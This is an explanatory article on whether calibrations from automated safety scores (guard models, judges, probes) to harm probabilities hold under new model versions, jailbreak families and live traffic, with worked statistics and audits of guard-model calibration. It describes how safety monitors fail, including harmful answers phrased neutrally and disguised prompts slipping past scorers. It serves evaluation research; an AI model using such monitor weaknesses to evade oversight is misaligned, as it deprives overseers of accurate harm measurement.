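# Whether a calibration from safety scores to harm holds for new model versions, new attacks and live traffic

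## What a score-to-harm calibration is and what can change around it

Safety evaluations of language models estimate how often a model's responses are harmful. Human readers give the most trusted judgments, but an evaluation produces far more text than people can read, so evaluators use an automated scorer for most of it. A higher score means a response is more likely to be harmful, but the score is not itself a probability of harm. Evaluators convert scores into probabilities with a calibration, which they learn by collecting trusted verdicts, called harm labels, on a small sample of scored responses and measuring how often responses with each score are harmful.

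Evaluators fit the calibration in one setting, the source, and reuse it in another, the target. The target may be a newer version of the model, a jailbreak that did not exist when the labels were collected, or conversations with real users. This reuse is called transport, and it succeeds if the property claimed in the source still holds in the target. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), the standard reference on fitting such calibrations, assumes that the data for training, fitting and testing all come from the same distribution. New model versions, new attacks and live traffic can each break that assumption.

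### Why evaluators use scores

Human labels are expensive, and published samples are small. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a language model scored every response, while one person labelled 185 of them and human labelling of the full set was left for future work. For *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), two authors labelled 200. Automated scoring is far cheaper. In *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), Lee, Moon and colleagues rescored 4,324 items with Jev, a commercial safety scorer, for 14 US cents.

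Harmful outputs can also be too rare for a small sample to catch. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to five models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer per request, always choosing the most likely next word, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) warn in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a model can look safe in a small beta test and still give out dangerous information when it handles billions of requests.

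Angell and colleagues' experiment needed three million responses per model, too many for human annotators to read, so an automated scorer decided which were harmful. The result therefore depends on the scorer's accuracy. If the scorer wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless responses, with each error independent, about 63% of the requests would show at least one "harmful" answer through scorer error alone.

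### Three kinds of scorer

A guard model is a classifier trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Most recent guard models are themselves language models, and they deliver the verdict by generating a word. Before it generates anything, a language model computes a number called a logit for every token (word or word fragment) in its vocabulary. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, take the logits *z* of the two verdict tokens, ignore all the others, and compute

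p(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_safe) + exp(z_unsafe)).

The probability depends only on the difference between the two logits. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, 2 gives 0.88, and 5 gives 0.993.

A judge is a language model or fine-tuned classifier that decides whether a response is harmful. Judges differ in what they return. Jev returns the probability that the answer to a fixed yes/no question is yes. The judge that Angell and colleagues used returns one of five values between 0 and 1, and they count 0.75 or more as harmful. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a guard model that writes out its reasoning before the verdict. 99.8% of its scores are 0 or 1, so an operator can change almost none of its verdicts by moving the threshold between those values.

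The third kind is the probe, a small classifier whose input is a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. If the activations come from the response model (the model whose outputs the probe scores), an update to that model changes the probe's input even where the text stays the same.

### The calibration map and how evaluators fit it

The calibration map is the function

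f(s) = P(harm | score = s).

If the calibration f gives f(0.9) = 0.6, then 60 of every 100 responses with a score of 0.9 are harmful. Evaluators fit f on labelled source data, commonly with one of three methods, without changing the scorer.

Platt scaling converts the scorer's raw logit z to σ(az + b), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. Fitting sets a and b to the values that make the observed harm labels most likely. Multiplying by a stretches or compresses the scores, and adding b shifts them all up or down.

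Temperature scaling divides the logit by a single number T, fitted in the same way. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that for a two-way verdict this is Platt scaling with b fixed at 0. A T above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5, which corrects overconfidence. A score of exactly 0.5 does not change, so the method cannot correct a scorer that leans towards one verdict overall.

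Isotonic regression finds the non-decreasing step function with the smallest squared error on the labelled sample, without assuming a formula for the curve. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) relies on the fact that the fitted values have the same average as the labels in that sample.

### Measuring a scorer, and why good ranking is not calibration

Suppose a scorer gives each of 1,000 responses one of four scores, and people then label all of them. The numbers are invented.

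| Score | Responses | Harmful | Harmless | Observed share harmful | Gap between score and share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 600 | 6 | 594 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 0.4 | 200 | 14 | 186 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| 0.7 | 100 | 20 | 80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of the gaps in the last column, weighted by each row's share of the responses. Here it is 0.20, which is poor. AUROC is the probability that a random harmful response scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties counted as half. It is 0.90 here, which is respectable. At a threshold of 0.7, the scorer flags 120 of the 900 harmless responses (a false-positive rate of 13.3%) and misses 20 of the 100 harmful ones (a false-negative rate of 20%).

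Replacing each score with the observed share beside it reduces the ECE on this sample to zero. AUROC and the error rates at the matching threshold stay the same, because the order of the responses doesn't change. An evaluator who knows only that a scorer ranks well therefore doesn't know what a score of 0.9 means. Guo and colleagues offer a reason why trained networks become miscalibrated. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident, and its confidence then exceeds its accuracy.

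In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) found that the guard model with the best ranking was not the best calibrated on benchmarks that mix prompts and responses. Qwen3Guard ranked unsafe items best on average but had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.138. Their own LLaDA-Guard ranked them slightly worse but had a lower ECE of 0.088.

Studies compute ECE in two ways. *ProbGuard* (2026) bins responses by predicted risk, as in the table. Guo and colleagues bin by confidence in the verdict, whichever verdict it is, and compare that confidence with accuracy. With the second method, scores of 0.1 and 0.9 both count as 90% confidence and fall in the same bin, where too little confidence in safe verdicts offsets too much confidence in harmful ones. This lowers the invented scorer's ECE from 0.20 to 0.14 on the same data.

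A safety score can also have a low ECE and still miss a lot of harm. Jev had an ECE of 0.014 on WildGuardTest, a set of human-labelled responses, yet Lee and colleagues found that it passed 30 of the 267 harmful responses as safe with a confidence of at least 0.93. If one in twenty of the responses that score 0.05 is harmful, the score is perfectly calibrated at that value, but those harmful responses still pass as safe.

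### Three uses that need different things to hold

The most demanding use of a calibration is to estimate the probability that a single item is harmful. An evaluator can say that a response scoring 0.9 is harmful with probability 0.6 only if f is right at 0.9 in the target. Even then, 0.6 is an average over all responses with that score, and a subgroup of them may be harmful much more often. Lee and colleagues use scores item by item in reinforcement learning. Each response to a harmful prompt receives a reward of one minus its harm probability, so an error on one response directly affects training.

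A threshold with a guaranteed false-positive rate depends only on how scores are distributed among harmless items. *ConformalGuard* (2026), a system for phishing messages rather than harmful model outputs, therefore calibrates on legitimate messages alone. It compares each new message with them and computes a p-value, roughly the share of legitimate messages that scored at least as high. It automatically blocks the message if that value is 0.005 or less. About one legitimate message in 200 should be blocked, however much phishing arrives, as long as new legitimate messages score like those used for calibration. The guarantee does not cover how much phishing gets through.

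Lee and colleagues used 100 labelled items to choose the lowest confidence threshold at which at least 95% of the confident verdicts were correct. That percentage depends on the mix of harmful and harmless items as well as on the scores within each group.

The last use is estimating the average harm rate of a whole population, such as all the responses of a new model. An evaluator scores the responses, applies f to each score and takes the mean. Landesberg and Narayan show that the error of this estimate equals the average difference between the true label and f(s) in the target population. If that average is zero, the estimate is right, even if f is too high for some responses and too low for others. They state that a zero average does not guarantee calibration within subgroups or at the extremes of the scale.

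The average harm rate can also be estimated from the scorer's error rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) combines a few expensive labels with many cheap verdicts from a judge, and corrects for how often the judge flags harmful and harmless responses. In the table above, the scorer flags 20% of all responses, 80% of the harmful ones and 13.3% of the harmless ones, so the simplest form of the correction gives a harm rate of (0.20 − 0.133) / (0.80 − 0.133), or 10%. This method does not use f, but it requires the two error rates to carry over.

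A change can leave a calibration accurate for one use but not for another. For example, a target might have the same number of responses at each score as before, but with ten harmful responses moved from a score of 0.9 to 0.1 and ten harmless ones moved the other way. The estimated average would still be 10% and still be correct, but the probability of harm at 0.9 would be 0.5 instead of 0.6, and the threshold at 0.7 would miss 30% of the harm instead of 20%. A claim that "the calibration held" is therefore hard to interpret unless it states which of these properties was checked.

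### What changes in practice

The most visible change is a new response model. Landesberg and Narayan stress that the map from score to label can shift even when the prompts stay the same, because a new model writes in a different style, which a judge may score higher. Their standard example is length, since judges often give longer answers higher scores regardless of quality.

The scorer changes as well, sometimes without its users choosing to change it. OpenAI warns in its moderation service guide that it plans to upgrade the underlying model continuously and that policies built on the model's scores "may need recalibration over time". Lee and colleagues propose that, after a version update, the team should repeat the offline checks, test whether the old threshold still meets its accuracy target, and repeat the training runs with the new version. If the team switches to a different scorer,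 they propose starting the whole process again.

The inputs can also change. Attackers move to new attack families, which are groups of jailbreak or injection prompts built by the same method. Benign traffic changes too, which affects the rate of false alarms. Lek and colleagues tested guard models on harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. WildGuard labelled 77% of these prompts correctly and Llama Guard 3 labelled 95% correctly. An operator's false-positive rate therefore depends on how often its users ask such questions.

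The share of harmful items is almost certain to differ between a labelled sample and live use, because researchers deliberately oversample harmful items. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* used 200 responses, half of which the judge had labelled "unsafe" and half "safe", so that safe responses would not dominate the sample. A calibration map fitted on such a sample will overstate the risk in traffic where harm is rare, unless it is corrected for the oversampling.

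The definition of harm can also change. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* announced a scorer that covers additional categories of harm. Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "Controversial", which Lee and colleagues count as safe when they use Qwen3Guard to track harm during training. A team that counted it as unsafe would get a different harm rate from the same responses. Statisticians classify all these changes as prevalence shift (the share of harmful items), covariate shift (the mix of items) or concept shift (what counts as harmful), and a single update can involve all three.

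### Harmful prompts and harmful responses

Guard models can classify whether a user's request is unsafe (prompt classification) or whether the model's answer is unsafe (response classification). Many detectors have test results only for prompts, but a harmful prompt can get a harmless response, as when a model refuses a request for bomb-making instructions.

In practice, a safety classifier's score for a response can depend heavily on the prompt. Liu and colleagues took 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts and replaced every response with a single blank space, which cannot harm anyone. On average, Llama-Guard3 gave the blank response a 63% probability of being safe after a safe prompt and 16% after an unsafe one.

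This kind of confusion affects refusals most. According to OpenAI's guide, a refusal can still trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content. In *Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026), three judges rated between 32% and 55% of responses as dangerous, compared with 15% under human labels, mainly because the judges marked safe refusals as dangerous. Judges can also miss harm. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, the judge disagreed with the human labels on 14 of 200 responses, and in 13 of those it had missed harm.

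A detector that catches 95% of attack prompts has a false-negative rate of 5%. The amount of harm that gets past it depends on how often the response model complies with the missed prompts, which can change with every new version of the model.

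## Theory: the conditions under which a calibration carries over

Whether a calibration carries over depends on which parts of the source setting stay the same in the target setting. Here *x* is an item (the prompt together with the response), *y* is its harm label and *s* is its score. A setting can be split into the share of harmful items, p(y), and the mix of items within the harmful and harmless groups, p(x|y). It can also be split into how common each item is, p(x), and the chance that a given item is harmful, p(y|x).

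Prevalence shift, also called label shift, changes p(y) and leaves p(x|y) unchanged. Covariate shift changes p(x) and leaves p(y|x) unchanged. Concept shift changes p(y|x). An evaluator who has no harm labels from the target has to assume that something stayed fixed. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) states that correcting for a shift is impossible without such an assumption.

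### Prevalence shift

Suppose a team fits a calibration on equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, then uses it on traffic where harm is rare. This is a pure prevalence shift if the proportions of harmful and harmless responses change but the distribution of scores within each group stays the same.

The correction comes from Bayes' rule. If π is the share of harmful items, the odds that an item with score s is harmful are

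f(s) / (1 − f(s)) = [p(s | harmful) / p(s | harmless)] × [π / (1 − π)].

The first bracket is the likelihood ratio: how much more common the score is among harmful items than among harmless ones. It is the same in source and target, so only the second bracket changes. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, with logit p standing for log(p / (1 − p)). Subtracting the source equation from the target equation then removes the likelihood ratio:

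logit p′ = logit p + logit(target prevalence) − logit(source prevalence).

Here p is the probability of harm at a given score in the source, and p′ is the probability at the same score in the target. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker give the version for any number of classes in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*. They multiply each class's probability by the ratio of that class's new frequency to its old one, then rescale the results to sum to one.

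The correction can be very large. Suppose a band of high scores contains 90% of harmful items and 5% of harmless ones, and is applied to 100,000 items at each of two prevalences of harm.

| | 50% harmful | 0.1% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful items | 50,000 | 100 |
| Harmful items in the band | 45,000 | 90 |
| Harmless items in the band | 2,500 | 4,995 |
| Share of the band that is harmful | 94.7% | 1.8% |

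The formula gives the same answer. The logit of 0.947 is 2.89, the logit of 0.001 is −6.91 and the logit of 0.5 is 0, so the corrected logit is −4.02, which corresponds to a probability of 1.8%. An evaluator who kept the old calibration would call nearly every item in the band harmful, when about 55 in every 56 are harmless.

The formula adds the same constant to the log-odds at every score. In Platt scaling this changes only the intercept b, which temperature scaling doesn't have. The AUROC and the error rates stay the same, so a threshold that an operator chose for its false-positive rate still works. A threshold chosen so that 95% of confident verdicts are correct may not.

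The odds equation also implies that when prevalence changes, f, the error rates or both must change too, unless the scorer separates harmful from harmless items perfectly. If f stays the same at every score, the likelihood ratio must have changed, and with it the error rate at some threshold. So if prevalence fell tenfold, a report that "the calibration held" cannot be true of both f and the error rates.

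Saerens and colleagues tried the correction on artificial data. They trained a small neural network on two equally common classes and tested it on data with other class proportions. When one class made up 10% of the test set, correcting with the true proportions raised accuracy from 90.1% to 94.0%. They drew the data from two fixed distributions, which guaranteed that the assumption behind the formula was true, so the experiment is no evidence that the assumption holds for text.

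The source prevalence to enter in the formula also depends on how the evaluator drew the sample. If evaluators select items by harm label, it is the share of harmful items in the sample. But *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* balanced its 200 responses by the judge's verdict. Selecting by score changes how many items have each score but not the share of items at each score that are harmful, so f is still correct for the pool from which the sample came, and the formula should use the pool's prevalence. Entering 50% because the sample is balanced by verdict would introduce a new error.

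### Covariate shift

The calibration f need not carry over to a new model, even if the harm policy and its readers stay the same. A given prompt and response should then get the same verdict whichever model wrote the response. But f(s) is the average chance of harm across the many different items with score s, so it can change if the new model changes the mix of those items.

Suppose two types of response score 0.7. Type A gives the instructions that the user asked for, and 80% of these responses are harmful. Type B refuses but discusses the subject at length, and 20% of these are harmful because they give too much away. In the source, 75% of the responses at this score are type A, so

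f(0.7) = 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65.

An update then makes the model refuse more often, and only 25% of the responses at 0.7 are type A:

f(0.7) = 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.35.

The calibration is off by 30 percentage points at this score, even though the scorer is the same and each response is as likely to be harmful as before. The constant from the prevalence formula won't generally correct this error, since the mix at 0.9 might not have changed. *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* makes the similar point that methods that correct for new class frequencies may fail when the distributions within the classes change too. Its proposed algorithm divides each class into subclasses and treats every shift as a change in how common the subclasses are.

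An evaluator who can tell the types apart can fit a separate calibration for each. The values f(0.7, A) = 0.8 and f(0.7, B) = 0.2 then carry over whatever the mix of types. Landesberg and Narayan's calibration can similarly take response length as an input alongside the judge's score, and adding length made their rankings of systems more accurate. This approach helps only with differences that the evaluator thought to measure.

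Importance weighting deals with a changed mix without sorting items into types. Each labelled source item gets the weight

w(x) = q(x) / p(x),

where p(x) and q(x) are how common the item is in the source and the target, and the evaluator refits f on the weighted sample. Lipton and colleagues credit the idea to a paper that Shimodaira published in 2000. Say the source has 100 labelled responses at a score of 0.7: 75 of type A, of which 60 are harmful, and 25 of type B, of which 5 are harmful. Each type A response gets a weight of 1/3 and each type B response a weight of 3. The weighted number of harmful responses is 60/3 + 5 × 3 = 35 out of a total weight of 100, which is the correct target value of 0.35.

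Weighting reduces precision because a few labels carry much of the weight. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw². In the example it is 43, so the 100 labels give about as much precision as 43 labels from the target. If the mix had moved from 99/1 to 1/99, the effective sample size would be about one, because the estimate would depend almost entirely on the single type B response.

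Weighting also requires overlap: every kind of item in the target must occur in the source. If a new attack family produces a kind of response that the source never contained, p(x) is zero and no weight can make up for the missing labels. Overlap is hard to get with long text. Landesberg and Narayan show that the chance that one model produces another's typical responses shrinks exponentially with response length. Evaluators also have to estimate the weights, and those estimates often fail in practice.

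### Concept shift, and telling the shifts apart

In concept shift, the verdict on the same item changes. If a company widens its harm policy to cover gambling advice, gambling advice that its readers passed last month now counts as harmful. The text and the scores stay the same, so the evaluator cannot detect the change from them. If only the policy changed, the evaluator can relabel the source sample under the new policy and refit f, without collecting any data from the target.

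Concept shift can also happen even if the policy stays the same. Lipton and colleagues mention cognitive science research showing that people classify an item differently depending on the items around it. Readers who move from a sample that is half harmful to traffic that is almost all harmless might therefore change what they count as harmful.

The most plausible assumption depends on what causes what. Lipton and colleagues use the example of diagnosis, where diseases cause symptoms. In a pneumonia outbreak more people are ill, but the illness looks the same on an X-ray, so prevalence shift is a sensible model. Attack prompts are somewhat similar, because the attacker's intention comes before the prompt. If the number of attackers grows but their methods stay the same, harmful prompts should keep the same distribution of scores.

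For responses, by contrast, the label depends on the text, since a reader looks at the text and then decides whether it is harmful. Covariate shift therefore usually describes a new model version better than label shift does, and the prevalence formula can be wrong even if the evaluator knows the new harm rate exactly. Lipton and colleagues add that neither assumption holds when something unobserved affects both the features and the label. In live traffic, for example, whether the user is a pharmacist or a teenager can affect both the question and whether the answer does harm.

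### What unlabelled scores cannot settle

Fresh scores are cheap, so an evaluator might hope to learn from them whether the calibration still holds. Suppose a scorer flags 8.5% of the responses in a target, and it flags 5% of harmless responses. Write *sensitivity* for the share of harmful responses that it flags, which is one minus the false-negative rate. The flag rate is

flag rate = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate.

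This is a single equation with two unknowns, prevalence and sensitivity. Very different situations satisfy it, as the counts per 10,000 responses show.

| | Less harm, mostly caught | More harm, mostly missed |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 4.1% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 40% |
| Harmful responses | 412 | 1,000 |
| Harmful and flagged | 371 | 400 |
| Harmless and flagged | 479 | 450 |
| All flagged responses | 850 | 850 |
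| Harmful and missed | 41 | 600 |

The operator sees 850 flags in both cases, but the amount of missed harm differs by a factor of 15. Reading only the flagged responses would hardly help to tell the two cases apart, because 44% of them are harmful in one case and 47% in the other. The cases differ mainly in the responses that the scorer passed, of which 0.4% are harmful in one case and 6.6% in the other.

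Unlabelled scores alone place no limit on f, even if we use their whole distribution instead of one threshold. For any histogram of target scores, we can choose any harmful share for each bar and split the bars in those proportions. The resulting harmful and harmless groups together reproduce the histogram exactly.

The correction for a scorer's error rates, which epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen correction, closes the gap by assuming that both rates are the same as in the source. The equation then has one unknown, and solving it gives

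prevalence = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

With a sensitivity of 90%, this is 0.035 / 0.85, or 4.1%. Saerens and colleagues describe the same method for any number of classes and call it the confusion-matrix method. Lipton and colleagues prove that its estimate converges to the truth as the samples grow if three conditions hold. Items within each class must be distributed as they were in the source, every class in the target must occur in the source, and the matrix of the scorer's verdicts against the true labels must be invertible. With two classes, the last condition means that the scorer flags harmful and harmless items at different rates. The scorer can be biased, inaccurate and uncalibrated, as long as its error rates within each class stay the same.

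A new attack family is quite likely to change those errors. If it cuts the sensitivity to 40% and the evaluator still enters 90%, the formula gives 4.1% when the true rate is 10%. The formula can also give 4.1% when no responses are harmful. This happens if users start asking more innocent questions with alarming words in them and the false-positive rate rises from 5% to 8.5%, because the flag rate is then also 8.5%.

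When harm is rare, a small error in the false-positive rate can greatly distort the estimated prevalence. Suppose the true prevalence is 0.1%, the sensitivity is 90%, and the evaluator assumes a false-positive rate of 5.0%. If the real rate is 5.1%, the estimate is 0.22%, more than double the true prevalence. If the real rate is 4.9%, the estimate is slightly below zero. Lipton and colleagues also get negative values for rare classes and set them to zero when they retrain a classifier, but this doesn't recover the true prevalence.

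A weak scorer increases the error in the estimate, because the formula divides by the difference between the scorer's two flag rates. An error of one percentage point in the measured flag rate moves the estimate by 1.2 points at a sensitivity of 90%, and by 2.9 points at 40%.

Even in the artificial experiment by Saerens and colleagues, where the distributions within the classes did not change, the method's estimates averaged 18.1% over ten runs when the true share was 10%. A likely cause is that they measured the network's error rates on its own training data, where a network tends to make fewer mistakes than on new data. If so, an evaluator who measured a guard model's error rates on a benchmark the model had seen in training would have the same problem.

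### Three conditions, from strongest to weakest

Researchers were replacing outcomes that are hard to measure with easier ones long before language models existed. Cancer trials take years to show whether a treatment prevents deaths, so researchers look for a surrogate endpoint they can measure sooner, such as tumour shrinkage. In *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, Prentice (1989) proposed a strict definition, under which a measurement is a surrogate only if a test for whether the treatments affect it is also a valid test for whether they affect the true outcome. His main working criterion is that, once the surrogate is known, the true outcome does not depend on which treatment the patient received.

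For safety scores, the "treatments" are the settings (model versions, attack families and periods of live traffic). The criterion then requires that, among responses with the same score, the probability of harm does not depend on the setting. This is the strongest of the three conditions because it has to hold across every setting in the comparison.

Prentice stresses that a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. Blood pressure might be a valid surrogate for heart disease when comparing blood pressure drugs, but probably not when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. By the same reasoning, a score that meets the criterion across five versions of a model might not meet it across five jailbreaks.

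Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" that many measurements would pass his test, and pointed to a large heart disease prevention trial. Its two groups differed clearly in blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol, but evidently did not show the expected difference in deaths from heart disease. Molenberghs et al. (2002) raise the technical objection that Prentice's working criteria match his definition only for binary endpoints. Most safety scores are not binary.

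A weaker condition is that, at each score, f has the same value in the source and in one particular target. For a yes/no harm label, this is Prentice's criterion restricted to two settings. Estimating a single item's risk requires this condition. The condition does not keep the false-positive rate fixed, because harmless items in the target may cluster at different scores than those in the source.

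The weakest of the three is the mean condition,

E_target[Y − f(S)] = 0,

where Y is 1 for a harmful item and 0 for a harmless one. An estimate of the average harm rate needs nothing more. Landesberg and Narayan point out that this condition is strictly weaker than Prentice-style independence, since errors at different scores may cancel.

Suppose the update that lowered f(0.7) from 0.65 to 0.35 also raised the true share of harm at a score of 0.2 from 5% to 15%. The target has 1,000 responses at 0.7 and 3,000 at 0.2. The old calibration predicts 650 harmful responses at 0.7 and 150 at 0.2, while the true counts are 350 and 450. Both total 800, so the estimated harm rate of 20% is exactly right. But an operator who blocks everything above 0.5 expects to miss 150 of the 800 harmful responses and actually misses 450.

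This kind of luck can also end when the mix of scores changes. If the number of responses at 0.2 doubles the next month and nothing else changes, the calibration predicts a harm rate of 13.6%, but the true rate is 17.9%. A small sample of target labels can test the mean condition, but passing is weak evidence about the next target unless f is also stable at each score. Prentice had a related difficulty. To make his tests equivalent, he had to assume that no treatment changes the surrogate in ways that cancel exactly in the average risk. He thought this assumption would usually be harmless but would still need justification.

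### The surrogate paradox

A surrogate, meaning a measurement used in place of the outcome itself, can be wrong about whether a treatment helps or harms. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* recounts the best-known case, a drug for irregular heartbeats. Regulators approved the drug because it reduced irregular heartbeats, and patients who had them were more likely to die of heart problems. Later trials found that the drug significantly increased the risk of cardiac death. This is an example of the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse.

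The same can happen with a model update. Suppose the old version gives 1,000 responses, of which 160 are harmful. 800 responses score low, and 5% of them are harmful. The other 200 score high, and 60% of them are harmful. In the new version only 100 of 1,000 responses score high, so the old calibration predicts 105 harmful responses. But the new version writes more of its harmful answers in neutral language, and 15% of its low-scoring responses are harmful. The actual number of harmful responses is therefore 135 + 60 = 195. The average score fell and harm rose, although high-scoring responses are more likely to be harmful than low-scoring ones in both versions. An evaluator who checked the new version only for a positive correlation between score and harm would miss that the old calibration no longer holds.

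*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions that the epidemiologist VanderWeele proposed for judging the danger. All of them translate to safety scores:

- Might the treatment affect the true outcome directly, without going through the surrogate? The neutral language in the example is a case of this.
- Might the surrogate and the outcome go together only because both depend on something else? A scorer that reacts to the prompt gives high scores after harmful prompts, which is also where harmful responses are common. A change that merely makes the prompts look innocent would lower the scores without making any response safer.
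- Might the treatment change the surrogate in some people, while the surrogate matters for the outcome in others? An update might shorten the model's refusals and so lower their scores. If those refusals were never harmful, the lower scores mean nothing, and harm can rise elsewhere unnoticed.

The answer "probably not" to all three questions is a judgement. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* warns that the statistical model behind Prentice's criteria leaves out common causes of the surrogate and the outcome, which can lead to the surrogate paradox. So a scorer that passes a statistical check of these criteria may still mislead when developers change the model.

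### Selection diagrams

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, complain that the literature on generalising results mostly lists threats, and that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". They propose drawing the assumptions instead. They start with a causal diagram, in which each arrow runs from a cause to its effect, and add a square selection node with an arrow into every variable whose mechanism might differ between the two populations. If a variable has no such arrow, the researcher is claiming that its mechanism is the same in both.

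A diagram for safety scores has four variables. The prompt has an arrow to the response, and both have arrows to the score and to the harm label. No arrow connects the score and the label, because they are separate measurements of the same text. Landesberg and Narayan also draw them this way. For a new model version, the selection node points to the response.

The calibration f carries over if fixing the score blocks every path from the selection node to the harm label. In this diagram, fixing the score leaves open a path that runs from the selection node to the response and then directly to the label. Fixing the text itself would block that path, so the chance that a given text is harmful carries over even when f does not.

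Some medical surrogates lie on the path from a treatment to a disease, and Pearl and Bareinboim also analyse a biological marker of this kind. In their example, a later population responds to the treatment with different levels of the marker. The effects measured at each level still carry over, and researchers only have to reweight them by how common each level is in the new population. An evaluator cannot use that result for a safety score, because the score is not on the path to harm. The response would be exactly as harmful if nobody had scored it. In this diagram, f is sure to carry over only if the score captures everything in the text that bears on harm.

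Moving the selection node shows what an evaluator can keep after other changes.

| What changed | Selection node points to | What the evaluator can keep |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Response | The harm verdict and the score for any given text |
| Attacks or users | Prompt | The harm verdict and the score for any given text |
| Scorer version | Score | The harm labels; rescore the labelled texts and refit f |
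| Harm policy | Harm label | The scores; relabel the texts and refit f |

The diagrams also give another explanation of why scores cannot identify the cause of a shift. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine applying the results of a trial in Los Angeles to New York. The treatment's effect depends on age, but the researchers recorded only language skill, which also depends on age. Skill levels differ between the cities. If the only reason is that New Yorkers learn languages at a younger age, the average effect carries over unchanged, but if New Yorkers are older, it needs an adjustment. The recorded data look the same either way. In both cases, people with the same skill level differ in age between the cities, so the effect at each skill level differs too.

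When an update changes both the model and the scorer, a rise in average scores is ambiguous in the same way. The new model's responses may be more harmful, or the new scorer may give higher scores to the same responses. In the second case, f has changed but the harm rate hasn't. The evaluator can distinguish the two by scoring old responses with the new scorer, if someone kept them.

Pearl and Bareinboim concede that their method requires knowing, at least roughly, where the two populations might differ. Developers know which component they replaced, but they rarely know what attackers changed or which users arrived last month. If every variable might have changed, the evaluator has to draw a selection node into each one. Nothing from the source then carries over, and the evaluator has to calibrate again using labels from the target.

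## Human-label audits across response models and attack families

Checking directly whether a reused calibration still holds requires fresh harm labels. In an audit, researchers collect responses from several models and attacks, have people label them, and compare the labels with a scorer's output. Three jailbreak audits published between 2024 and 2026 together measure calibration error, ranking, and error rates at a threshold, but none fits a full calibration map in one setting and checks it score by score in another.

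### Nine guard models on twelve datasets

Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models, all from 2023 and 2024, on twelve public datasets. The guards were three versions of Llama Guard, two Aegis guards from NVIDIA, WildGuard, MD-Judge, and two classifiers from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests for testing jailbreaks. Liu and colleagues computed expected calibration error (ECE) from each guard's confidence in its verdict, using 15 bins. WildGuard had the lowest average ECE on prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on responses, at 11.4%.

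Calibration differs widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. The Llama-based HarmBench classifier had an ECE of 15.1% on HarmBench's own responses and 52.5% on WildGuardTest. Llama Guard 3's error rates also varied across four sets of responses.

| Dataset | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 4.0% | 46.0% |
| SafeRLHF | 17.7% | 35.8% |
| HarmBench | 35.3% | 3.7% |
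| WildGuardTest | 3.5% | 35.6% |

These differences would make the Rogan–Gladen correction inaccurate, because it assumes that both error rates stay the same across datasets. Suppose an evaluator measured the rates on WildGuardTest and used them to estimate how many of the HarmBench responses are harmful. Llama Guard 3 flags about 63% of those responses, so the estimate would be (0.63 − 0.035) / (0.644 − 0.035), or about 98%. By the human labels, 45% are harmful. The datasets also define harm differently, so concept shift may explain part of the gap.

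Liu and colleagues then tested the guards on a HarmBench set of 602 items with jailbreak prompts. WildGuard classified the prompts well, with an F1 of 92.8%, but its ECE was 34.9%. F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision, where precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. The other five guards that can classify prompts had ECEs between 40.4% and 69.3%.

WildGuard's F1 of 92.8% and ECE of 34.9% on jailbreak prompts suggest that it was mainly underconfident on them, although Liu and colleagues describe the guards' general problem as overconfidence. An F1 of 92.8% means that at most 13.4% of the verdicts were wrong. Overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the share of wrong verdicts, so at least 21.5 of the 34.9 points must come from bins where WildGuard was right more often than its confidence implied, which means that many of its scores were too close to 0.5.

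The guards were generally better calibrated on responses to the same attacks, with ECEs between 12.1% and 30.8%. Liu and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks change the prompts more than they change the responses.

### Ten response models and small samples

Liu and colleagues split the HarmBench set by response model to test whether calibration depends on which model wrote the response. They kept ten subsets of 33 to 69 responses each. The original Llama Guard had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 10.5% on responses from Llama 2 and 49.4% on those from Solar. WildGuard's ECE ranged from 9.2% on Qwen's responses to 37.3% on Koala's.

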